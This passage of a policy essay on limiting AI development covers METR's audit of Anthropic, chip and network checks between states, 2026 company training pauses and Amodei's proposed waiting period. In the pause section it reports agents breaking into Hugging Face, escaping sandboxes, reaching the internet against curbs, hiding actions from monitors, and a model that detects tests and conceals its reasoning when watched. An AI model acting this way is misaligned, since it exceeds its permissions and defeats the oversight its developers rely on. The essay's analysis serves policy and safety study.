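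But METR was studying the speed of research, not auditing compliance with a limit. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that METR worked from records and interviews without trying the unreleased models itself, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests. An inspector enforcing a law could not accept that last condition, because the company could decline any request that might reveal a violation.

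METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index designed by Epoch AI, which combines scores on many tests into a single number. METR found that this number has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. By this measure, Anthropic made about two years of progress at its old pace in one year.

The interval makes the result look more precise than it is because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how the difficulty of the test questions is spread give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well. When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4. Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. Most of the team settled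 on about twice the old pace for well-specified tasks but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

METR was more confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. An auditor who only counted FLOP would have seen nothing unusual. METR guesses that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the speedup by October, though it calls this very uncertain and thinks other factors mattered a good deal in late 2025. One employee said hiring was probably the biggest of these.

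The interviews and polls were much less useful as measurements. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, six times METR's estimate for the pace of model improvement. Both estimates could be right because an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still wait weeks for chips. In May, METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and their framing could have affected the answers.

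#### What the access added

Outsiders could not have reached the same result from public information. As thezvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at released models could argue that Anthropic's Mythos model was a single jump and that progress was otherwise steady. The unreleased models make that argument hard to defend. An observer who sees only released models will therefore be months late in checking any limit that depends on how fast AI is improving, such as IFP's thresholds for automated research.

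Access also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and internal accounts. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but readers were unlikely to guess from it how close the estimate was to two.

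METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. If an estimate could be 1.3 or 3, no observer can determine whether a company has crossed a threshold of 2. The drafters therefore have to either give someone the authority to decide or choose a trigger that observers can measure more precisely, such as the date of a training run.

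METR's understanding of the possible bottlenecks to further progress changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. It found nothing likely to block progress over the next 12 months, but a team that had stopped after a month might have published a different conclusion.

#### Is the access "employee-like"?

The newsletter writer thezvi credits the companies with letting evaluators in, but says they are not giving the full, employee-like access they promised. He thinks such access is expensive and annoying to provide because even a well-meaning developer has intellectual property to hide.

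METR has no access to model architecture, and Anthropic can require redactions in what METR publishes. Before the October announcement, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had since become more open, according to CNA. In the assessment published in November, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

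Still, METR described its access to internal data as unprecedented, and Brinsa reports that the access exceeded the team's expectations. So there is stronger evidence of restrictions on what evaluators may publish than on what they may see. The November assessment was a separate project, which makes it an imperfect test of the October terms.

### Trade secrets, payment and appointment

The evidence that best explains why a company is speeding up is also what its competitors most want to see. McCandlish defends the redactions partly on commercial grounds and partly because details of what drives the speedup would give other developers "a roadmap" to go faster. That would worsen the danger METR is studying. His argument is reasonable, and he accepts that the redactions mean others can't easily check METR's work. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss,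 and said that the public now has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal.

A second team could reduce that problem by reading the same unredacted evidence and reporting whether it agrees. But everyone who holds a company's secrets is another target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models, though it believes the attackers did not access anything sensitive.

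Secrecy is less of an obstacle when the observer only has to check a limit. METR was trying to explain a speedup, which requires evidence that readers can weigh. An inspector can report whether a company trained anything above 10^26 FLOP between January and June while keeping the details confidential, though the public must still trust the inspector. This is a practical reason to write limits in terms of dates and quantities, even where a judgment about risk would better match the drafters' concerns.

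People's trust in an inspector depends partly on how it is funded. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though AI companies supply access and tokens (free use of their models). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR's funding comes from individuals, philanthropic organizations and public bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. METR reported commitments of around $71 million over six months, so at its present size it does not need the companies' money, but it does need them to grant access. A developer that dislikes a report can offer less access next time, which gives the evaluator a reason to be tactful.

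Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as one of its requirements, meaning that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR fits this description well. Accenture, whose AI business Faculty is another of Anthropic's evaluators, fits it less well. Tom's Hardware reports that Accenture and Anthropic have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together. Accenture is big enough to survive without Anthropic's business, but it has far more to lose from an unwelcome finding than METR, a charity that takes no fees.

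Anthropic's executives compare the embedded program to bank supervision, where examiners work inside the bank. The program's reviewers also work on site, but they don't have the same authority. Bank examiners work for the state, and a bank can't choose them, restrict them to certain files or dismiss them. Anthropic chose METR and wrote the program's terms with it. Critics instead compare the program to accounting, where companies choose and pay their own auditors and conflicts of interest are an old problem. They conclude that only state regulation is adequate.

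In the White House Accord of September 2026, six technology companies pledged to work with independent auditors, but the accord has no legal force. A law could fund observers through a levy on all developers and let a regulator assign them, so that no company would choose its own. That would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, though it would also give officials the kind of power that opponents of AI limits fear. An evaluator chosen by the company is much better than none for a short voluntary measure, but competitors seem to have little reason to accept one for a limit that costs the company billions and lasts for years.

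### Checks between rival states

Inspection is harder when the inspectors come from a rival state, because a data center may hold military work as well as company secrets, and the weights of a frontier model are worth stealing. No agreement of this kind is in force, so every check below is a proposal except monitoring from outside, which intelligence services can already do.

Large sites are fairly easy to find. An H100 chip uses up to 700 watts, or about twice that with its share of servers and cooling. A cluster of 100,000 needs roughly 140 megawatts, more than 100,000 American homes use on average. It requires a substation and extensive cooling equipment, both visible to satellites. Sixteen of the chips need about 22 kilowatts, which would not stand out in an office building. Satellites can therefore help verify a limit on frontier training, but not the 16-chip rule in MIRI's draft.

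Counting chips sets an upper bound on how much training a country could do. Inspectors would compare sales and customs records with the serial numbers of the chips they find. But if a country has ten million chips and the count is 99% complete, 100,000 chips are uncounted, enough to reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about five months. A count is therefore most useful for spotting a large hidden program, and inspectors would need other evidence to rule out a single training run.

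Inspectors on site can see whether the declared chips are there and how the owner has connected them. Their simplest check is to confirm that chips have no power. They can do this by reading meters and putting seals and cameras on the racks, without learning anything about what the chips did before. But while the chips are off, hospitals, businesses and everyone else cannot use them. At an illustrative rent of $2 per chip per hour, keeping 100,000 chips idle would cost about $1.75 billion a year.

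Most proposals would stop only training and let inference continue, so observers need to tell the two apart. In pretraining, thousands of chips repeatedly calculate and then exchange results in step, for weeks. Inference follows user demand, rising in the day and falling at night. Sensors on power lines and cooling systems could detect some of this difference without reading any data. But reinforcement learning mixes the two, since a model produces many attempts at a task, as in inference, and then updates its weights based on the results. Power sensors also can't reveal whether a model doing pure inference is writing code for its successor.

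Watching the network gives better evidence because training moves so much data between chips. If a model has a trillion weights and each weight's update takes two bytes, one full exchange of updates is two terabytes. Over a link of one gigabit a second, each exchange takes about 4.4 hours, so a run that needs 50,000 exchanges would take 25 years. The same link could carry roughly 30 million tokens of text a second to users. Inspectors could therefore divide a data center into small groups of chips and allow only slow links between them, leaving inference largely unaffected.

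Limits on the links between groups work only if each group is too small to do significant training by itself, and training methods that need less communication would gradually weaken them. Limiting links is less intrusive than recording the traffic, which could expose customers' data and the company's methods. Barnett and colleagues consider such limits ready now. The limits would not stop AI agents from doing research inside each group.

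Hardware attestation would be the most precise check. A chip would contain a secret key that nobody can extract, and would use it to sign a statement about itself, such as which software it is running or how many operations it has done for a given job. An inspector abroad could verify the signature without seeing the data. Some chips can already prove their identity and their basic software this way. Proving what a whole data center did over six months is much harder, and Barnett and colleagues found no working prototypes. China and the United States would also both have to trust the chip's designer, which would be hard for either country if the designer came from the other.

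| Check between states (all on paper) | What it would show | What it leaves uncertain | Intrusiveness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and power data | Where the large sites are | Small sites, and what chips are doing | Low | Now |
| Chip counts | Most training a country could do | Chips missing from the count | Moderate | Now for declared sites; a full inventory takes months |
| Inspectors confirm chips are off | No use at that site | Undeclared sites | Low for secrets, very high in cost | Now, if states grant entry |
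| Slow links between groups of chips | No large training run across groups | Small runs, AI research through inference | Moderate | Now |
| Recording network traffic | Whether chips are training together | The purpose of the work | High | Needs development |
| Hardware attestation | Which software ran, and how much | Chips without the feature, flaws in the design | Low once installed | Needs development |

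In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart accept that many of the ideal technical checks are not yet feasible, but argue that more access, such as physical inspection, can often replace them. In an Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues adopt deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still conclude that states could verify many kinds of agreement without speculative advances in technology. Plan A, a proposal for a slowdown agreed between states, estimates that its verification technology would take one to two years to develop.

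These estimates are encouraging, but nobody has tried any of this at scale between two countries that distrust each other. Scher and Thiergart's argument also replaces an engineering problem with a political one. A government that won't accept a sensor on its network may be even less willing to accept a foreign inspector in the building.

### Setting up the checks before the limit

Each check takes time to set up, which restricts when a phase can begin. Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators on 12 September 2026, and the company announced on 15 October that METR had access. That was 33 days later, even though Anthropic was willing and already knew METR. Answering a difficult question can then take months. METR's assessment lasted 79 days, more than five times as long as Anthropic's 14-day wait and about as long as the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law. Checking whether staff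 used a particular model would be quicker than estimating how much AI speeds up research, but an observer who arrived on the first day of a two-week limit would have time to do little more than read the documentation.

If a limit ends before observers can set up their checks, outsiders have to trust the developer to keep it. This would be true of a two-week limit at a developer without embedded evaluators. Observers who are already in place can still check a short limit. METR's staff had desks at Anthropic six weeks before Amodei announced the 14-day wait, so they could help verify that limit if Anthropic lets them see the relevant logs and report on them.

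Verification between states would take much longer to set up. MIRI's draft gives countries 120 days to bring their larger clusters into declared facilities, and Plan A estimates that more precise verification technology is one to two years away. If the United States and China agreed tomorrow to a six-month limit on training but not inference, it would expire before that technology existed. They could trust each other to comply, or they could choose a limit that cruder tools can verify, such as turning off a share of the chips or slowing the links between them.

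A longer agreement could begin with the crude version and relax it later. For example, half of the largest clusters might stay off under seal for the first two years while both governments tested attestation on the rest. Once the test succeeded, the sealed chips could return to service for inference. Both sides would have a reason to finish the work, since every month of delay would leave expensive chips idle. If training rules instead applied immediately and the monitoring equipment arrived later, a party that meant to cheat would have a reason to delay the engineering.

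Existing hardware also limits the pace. Even after engineers build a chip that can attest to its work, millions of older chips will remain in use for years unless their owners retire them or fit them with extra devices. An agreement that relied on attestation alone would have to exclude the older chips or wait for them to wear out.

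## What can a limit of weeks to a year achieve?

Short limits are the only kind anyone has tried. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each paused parts of their own training twice. Three of these pauses lasted days or weeks, and the fourth, Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run, is still in force. No law required any of them. Neither Amodei's proposed legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days nor any proposed limit of six months or a year has been put into effect.

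### The company pauses of 2026

| | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, summer | Anthropic, November to January |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, and the largest planned run | Training, tests and internal use of the most capable models with tools | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, and outside cyber evaluations | Pretraining of the next frontier model |
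| What could continue | Pretraining, service to customers | AI agents' attacks on OpenAI's own defenses, service to customers | Other training | Post-training, research with existing models |
| Stated length | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | None | Several weeks | At least six weeks |
| Condition for restarting | Tighter security, as judged by OpenAI | More safeguards, as judged by OpenAI | Anthropic's discretion | Enough progress on safety and security, as judged by Anthropic |
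| Who outside could confirm it | No embedded evaluators yet | METR and Redwood Research knew parts of the systems but had not verified related fixes | METR had access from 12 August, for a different study | METR, through its embedded evaluators |
| What followed | Release of GPT-6 Astra from 3 September | Restart on 1 October, without internet access | Release of Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September | Still in force |

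OpenAI's first pause came after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The purpose was to strengthen security, according to iTnews' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security*. OpenAI said on 18 August that it had stopped deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026).

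The extra time produced better information about the model, but the information did not change the outcome. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that safety testers found Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a test, so its good behavior there was weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. The model also wrote out much less of its reasoning when told that a person was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. According to AFP, the rollout began on 3 September, six days after the big run restarted. 80,000 Hours tells the story to argue for a slowdown, but the sequence of dates doesn't depend on its opinion.

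The second pause began on 20 September, 23 days after that restart. An agent had exploited a configuration error and reached an outside chatbot from a training run that should have had no internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and all other training, testing and inference in which its most capable models used tools, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

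During the halt, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found vulnerabilities in almost every service that gave models limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. They escaped from sandboxes (sealed-off test environments), moved between systems and found ways to communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. OpenAI patched the flaws and tightened its network, then resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference on 1 October, 11 days after the halt began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

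OpenAI resumed training after its September halt but didn't announce this until 22 days later, on 23 October. The delay was twice as long as the halt itself. If a competitor had promised to stay idle for as long as OpenAI did, it would have stayed idle three weeks longer than it had to.

Outsiders couldn't fully confirm the repairs either. METR and Redwood Research had found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

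The halt left some lasting restrictions. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and intends to continue until it thinks its safeguards are adequate. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes safety reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use and again before it goes to customers. Staff must also write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough for its next use. OpenAI says these requirements slow its releases, and it has held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra. None of these measures caps the size of a training run, but the permanent reviews may eventually delay more work than the 11-day halt did.

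Anthropic's summer pause is the least documented of the four. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August, the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. These environments are simulated workplaces, such as computer networks, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards. Anthropic, like OpenAI, had disclosed cases in which its models took unauthorized actions on other organizations' systems. The day after the post, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, according to 9to5Mac. The pause evidently left enough other work going for the company to keep releasing models.

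The delay now in force is more restrictive, since a company can't build its next pretrained model without pretraining it. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Dozens of technical employees have already taken on work in alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others are due to join them, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). If Amodei isn't satisfied with progress by January, the company will extend the delay. He says no security incident prompted it, so it is the only one of the four that he presents as a precaution. The company has also pushed back the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones, according to The Straits Times.

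Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A developer with a three-month lead would lose almost half of it. But the delay stops only pretraining, so Anthropic can use those weeks, and the chips pretraining would have used, to improve its existing models.

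Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic had listed on Nasdaq on 19 November, raising $81 billion, and its shares had dipped below their offer price the week before Amodei announced the delay. On the day of the announcement, they rose 15.9%. One day's trading in a newly listed stock is poor evidence of how shareholders would react to a year's delay, but it weakens the claim that investors punish any company that slows down.

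The record is therefore fairly good on security engineering, where a company can attack its own systems, patch what it finds and move staff in days or weeks, but much weaker on alignment. OpenAI resumed training in October because it had contained its models better. By its own account, it relies heavily on sandboxes because it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. Nobody has shown that a pause of a few weeks can remove that reliance. The August tests suggest that one of the more useful results of a pause can be testers stating clearly that they don't know.

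### Promises with a competitor clause

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that pledge in the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, which took effect on 24 February. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

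OpenAI had already made a similar change. As 80,000 Hours points out, the company updated its framework in 2025 to say it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections.

Both exceptions are understandable, because if a careful company pauses while a careless one continues, the world may end up with the careless company's model and lose the careful one's influence. But if American developers are only a few months apart, few of them will have a "significant lead", so the exception will apply most of the time and each company's promise will depend on what the others do.

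Nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic delayed its pretraining, so a company may well pause without having promised to. But a rule would let regulators, competitors and foreign governments plan ahead, which they can't do when a pause depends on a chief executive's decision in November that nobody could have predicted in October.

Amodei still makes one broad promise, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks it can be, or how he would find out if he were wrong. The criticism seems fair, especially after the Astra tests. If a model behaves better when it detects that it is being watched, waiting for clear evidence of danger could mean waiting too long.

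Amodei argues for a law. He writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and that a single company could endanger the public by backing out of its voluntary commitments.

### Amodei's waiting period

His essay of 30 November sets out five principles for American legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of training and internal use as well as release. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies. The fourth principle is the waiting period. The fifth is a power, with no fixed length, to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

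For 60 to 90 days after it finished training a frontier model, a company could not use that model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. Regulators could extend this waiting period, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek report on the essay. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons to keep a nuclear reactor's chain reaction from running away. The chain reaction in his comparison is recursive self-improvement.

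He gives two other reasons for the wait. It would keep people involved in developing AI, and it would give them time to run longer safety tests and build better protections before the model could influence its successor. That time matters because a misaligned model that helped build the next one might pass on its faults, or hide them. The AI Futures Project makes the same argument for its nine-month rule.

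Amodei says that models can't yet build their successors without human intervention but may soon be able to. Before its listing, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI (Hyperdimensional, *Iron Makes Iron*, 2026). A few days later, METR published an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

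Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the waiting period is not law and that AI legislation in the United States has largely stalled.

Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new model for work on capabilities. Staff may use the model for safety work right away. Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait over time, and that even a short one prevents a new model from starting on the next generation immediately. He announced the trial only on 30 November, so there are no results yet.

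#### How much would a wait slow things down?

The effect of a limit depends on how quickly a company can build each new generation of models. Suppose it takes D days to build a new model with the help of the previous one, and the company must wait W days before it may use each new model. If the wait adds to the building time, the company produces 365/(D + W) generations a year. The figures below are illustrative, since no company publishes its value of D.

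| Days to build a generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 3.0 a year | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 60 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 30 | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |

A 90-day wait cuts the number of generations by about 43% if each takes 120 days to build, and by 75% if each takes 30 days. The same wait restricts AI research more as the research gets faster, which makes the control rod a reasonable comparison. Even if a company could build a new model instantly, a 90-day wait would limit it to about four generations a year, and a 14-day wait would limit it to 26.

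Anthropic's trial is therefore too short to slow a company down much at today's pace. It reduces three generations a year to 2.7, a difference that ordinary delays in getting chips could easily hide. The trial is more useful as practice, because staff will learn how to keep a model away from one kind of work while they use it for another, and outside observers can see whether the records are good enough to check.

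#### What the wait leaves out

The table assumes that all work on the next model stops during the wait, but researchers would carry on with help from older models. Suppose the previous model does the work half as fast as the new one would. A company that needs 120 days per generation would then complete 45 days' worth of work during a 90-day wait. The remaining 75 days' worth would follow the wait, so each generation would take 165 days, and the company would produce 2.2 a year instead of 1.7.

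With D at 30 days, the same assumption causes a bigger problem. The older model could do 30 days' worth of work in 60 days, so the company would finish the next generation before it was allowed to use the current one. The wait would still delay the company, but it would no longer guarantee a limit of four generations a year.

If the older model works only a tenth as fast, the guarantee comes close to holding again. In 90 days it would do nine days' worth of work, the new model would do the other 21, and the company would produce about 3.3 generations a year. A waiting period is therefore most effective when each model is far better at research than the last, and least effective when progress is gradual or comes mainly from people and chips. This should appeal to someone who fears a sudden takeoff, but someone who worries about steady growth in capability would also need a limit on training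 compute.

A law would also have to define when training ends. Developers save copies of a model throughout a run, and a copy saved a week before the end may be nearly as good at research as the final model. If the rule covered only the finished model, a company could use that copy immediately. It could also split one large improvement into many small updates and claim that none of them was a new frontier model. But if every small update restarted the waiting period, the company might never be allowed to use a current model. The simplest solution is probably to start the waiting period when a model first passes a set capability level, whether or not training has finished, but that requires frequent tests during the run.

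The power to extend the waiting period also needs a limit. An agency that could add 90 days as often as it liked could turn the wait into an indefinite ban on using new models in research. But the agency needs some power to extend, because otherwise it would have to let a model help develop its successor even if tests had just shown that the model deceived its testers.

#### Objections from both directions

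Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity in Hyperdimensional, thinks the worry about recursive self-improvement has become unfocused. He agrees that handing AI companies over to AI would be a bad idea, and he supports laws to keep people in control. But he separates that risk from what he calls weak recursion, in which a technology is key to making more of itself. He says developers have long used AI to improve AI, and rules that treat this as inherently harmful would ignore the harm to economic growth, national security and the ability to compete with other countries.

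Amodei's wait is milder than the measures Ball seems most worried about, because it postpones the use of a model rather than prohibiting it. But it applies to ordinary AI assistance as well as to AI in charge. A programmer who wanted the new model to fix a bug in the training code would have to wait three months, even though she would read every line of the fix herself. A drafter could exempt work that people closely supervise, but auditors would then have another boundary to check.

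Ball also cites skeptics who attribute Anthropic's growth in capability to its spending on compute, which is growing even faster. If they are right, a wait would change little, because chips would keep arriving during it. METR's assessment suggests otherwise, but the skeptics have some reason to remain unconvinced while most of its evidence is redacted.

Others think the proposal is too weak. Common Dreams reports that AI safety experts expect it won't stop the most dangerous advances, and Casar wants a ban instead of a slower pace. By the arithmetic above, they are partly right, because a company under a 90-day wait would still produce a new generation every few months, and the law wouldn't prevent one of those models from being the one critics fear. The wait would give people more time to notice a dangerous model, provided the tests work and someone has the power to act on the results.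 Amodei's fifth principle is meant to supply that power, which suggests that the waiting period shouldn't become law without it.

### How long can one country hold back?

If the United States adopted a limit and China didn't, the limit would stop being useful once Chinese developers reached the capability it was meant to prevent, because the danger would then exist anyway. The American lead over China therefore restricts how long such a limit can usefully last.

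MIRI estimates the lead at about six months. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead. The AI Futures Project puts the lead in raw capability at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted.

The four to eight months is how long ago American developers were where Chinese developers are now, while the year is how long Chinese developers would take to cover that distance without help. They now get a good deal of help from distilling American models and adopting methods that American researchers discovered. If the Americans stopped, there would soon be nothing new to copy. Making four to eight months of American progress in a year means moving at one-third to two-thirds of the American pace. ChinaTalk estimates that a gap of six or seven months would roughly double if Chinese developers could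 learn less from American ones, which implies about half the American pace and so falls within that range.

These are all judgments about something nobody has tried. They depend most on how much Chinese developers can do alone, which is also the factor outsiders know least about.

#### The usable time is shorter than the lead

If the United States wanted to stay ahead, it would have to restart training before China caught up. Fithian estimated a training run of four to six months for GPT-6 Astra. To have a new model of that kind ready when China caught up in month 12, the United States would have to restart training between month six and month eight. If China needed only six months, a complete halt could last two months at most. Developers could somewhat shorten the time they needed after the halt by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, and by preparing code and data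 during the halt. Even so, a one-year halt based on a one-year lead would leave no time to restart.

A slowdown can last longer than a halt before Chinese developers catch up. The company that builds a generation in 120 days and then has to wait another 90 moves at 57% of its former pace, assuming that each generation brings an equal advance. If Chinese developers continued at the full former American pace, they would close a six-month gap in 14 months and a 12-month gap in 28. If they moved at less than 57% of that pace, they would never catch up. These figures are again illustrative, but they show why a waiting period is easier to defend against the China objection than a pause.

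The bound also tightens as AI research speeds up. With 30 days per generation, the same wait would cut the American pace to a quarter, and a competitor at full speed would close a six-month gap in eight months. The wait therefore restrains runaway progress best when it also uses up the lead fastest. An agency that could extend the wait would have to watch Chinese progress as closely as the company's safety tests.

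#### Does a pause give the lead away?

President Trump has cited the risk of China catching up as a reason for lighter rules, and has warned that strict regulation could slow American progress. The argument has some force even for people who care mainly about safety. If an American limit only let a less careful developer reach dangerous capabilities first, the United States would lose its influence without making AI any safer. The lead is also hard to rebuild, so a country that gives up six months of it for a limit that achieves nothing will have less of a lead left when the danger is greater.

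Amodei accepts the premise and wants to enlarge the lead. He wants Congress to block shipments of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cut off Chinese users' remote access to data centers. He also wants better protection for model weights and secret methods, and stronger measures against distillation. He thinks these steps would keep the United States far enough ahead to build its models more carefully. He backs three bills, which thezvi lists as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. They are not yet law, so the larger lead he is counting on is not assured.

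The AI Futures Project replies differently, arguing that a limit would slow China too. The estimates of how long China would take to catch up already account for it having fewer models and methods to copy. American companies are also far from being able to keep a determined state out of their systems. If they race to a very capable model, China might steal it and have the same capabilities almost immediately.

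A pause could then increase the lead. Suppose an American company is eight months ahead in raw capability, but a foreign intelligence service can steal each new model within a month of its completion. The company's real lead is one month. If it halts for four months and makes theft impossible, it will be four months ahead when it restarts, even if its competitor works at full speed throughout.

The weak assumption is that four months would be enough. OpenAI's agents found holes in almost every service with limited internet access, and Anthropic counted more than 18,000 issues in its internal systems. This is evidence that a few weeks of effort can fix a lot, but also that a lot had been wrong at companies that were already trying to secure their systems. A state's intelligence service has more patience than a team of test agents, and it can bribe employees. A pause also protects only what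 a company has yet to build, because it can't recover what a thief has already copied.

Much of the disagreement is about what Chinese developers would do after catching up. If they are mostly followers, they will slow down as they approach the American frontier, and the United States will have time to respond. thezvi thinks the lead is larger than Amodei implies, partly because he doubts that China would push the frontier far after reaching it. If Chinese developers could also lead, the United States would fall behind once they caught up. The estimates of China's compute favor the view that they are mostly followers, since the United States has about nine times as much, by Parrack's account. But that advantage matters less if a limit keeps American developers from using their compute for training.

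The AI Futures Project also points out that the United States could drop its limit if Chinese dominance became imminent. This makes a domestic limit less risky, but only if American officials can tell how far China has come. They can test only the models that Chinese companies release, and METR's work at Anthropic showed how far a developer's unreleased models can be ahead of its public ones. A cautious government would therefore drop the limit early, which further shortens the usable time.

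A domestic limit could also last longer than the lead alone would allow if China adopted one of its own. The AI Futures Project thinks this could happen even without a treaty, because the Chinese government has its own reasons to want AI development to go safely. American experience with audits and compute rules would then help the two countries reach a formal agreement. The project estimates that the United States could gain at most a year or so by acting alone if China did not respond, while an international agreement could gain years and potentially decades.

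## What would justify a limit of ten years or more?

No country has a ten-year lead in AI, so a limit that long would need an agreement between the United States and China. The three main designs are only proposals, and each sets its length differently. The hardwired pause would last as long as controls on chips can keep anyone from training a better model. The AI Futures Project's Plan A follows a timetable that ends with superintelligence in 2040. MIRI's treaty would last until people know how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades.

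### The hardwired pause

Under this proposal, published as a working paper in October 2026, factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. As the new chips arrived, owners would retire the old ones, so that nobody could use them to restart the race. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, who wrote the paper with others, say in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* (published in English by Mint) that the pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how fast training becomes more efficient.

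Training chips differ from inference-only chips because training involves more than running data through the model. The chip must also work backward from the error to calculate how much each weight contributed to it, then update the weights and exchange the updates with thousands of other chips. This takes extra memory, weights that the chip can overwrite, and fast links between chips. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher, told Nautilus that an inference-only chip would restrict the operations that training needs. It could also block any model that had not passed safety standards.

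The most extreme version builds the weights into the chip. Taalas, a Canadian company that AMD has agreed to buy, already designs such chips. According to Network World's *AMD to buy Taalas, maker of model-specific AI chips for enterprise inference*, Taalas can switch to a new model by changing two metal layers, but only before a chip leaves the factory. After that, the chip can run only one model. Running the model costs less because the chip doesn't have to fetch weights from memory. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the chip still has to move the model's intermediate results around, which limits the savings.

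Few businesses today want chips that carry a single fixed AI model, since a new model can make one obsolete within months. During a pause on new models, a chip carrying the best approved model would stay current for years, so buyers would have a commercial reason to choose hardware that also enforces the pause.

#### Why about ten years?

The chip supply chain makes a long pause plausible. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet machines that print advanced chips, and it depends on mirrors from one German company, Zeiss. China can build the second-best kind of machine but still needs foreign components, according to Fithian. He also told Nautilus that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI, and that existing chips are well documented because businesses declare expensive equipment to reduce their taxes.

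Controls on factories can't remove chips that are already hidden, and a hidden stock becomes more useful as training methods improve. Suppose a dangerous model needs ten times as much compute as GPT-6 Astra, which is equivalent to a million chips running for five months. A group with 1,000 hidden chips would need more than 400 years to train it. To let the group finish in six months, better methods would have to cut the compute needed by a factor of about 830. The table shows how long that reduction would take at three rates of improvement, and how much sooner the group could finish in six months if it had 10,000 hidden chips. The figures are illustrative.

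| Compute needed falls each year by a factor of | 1,000 hidden chips | 10,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 17 years | 11 years |
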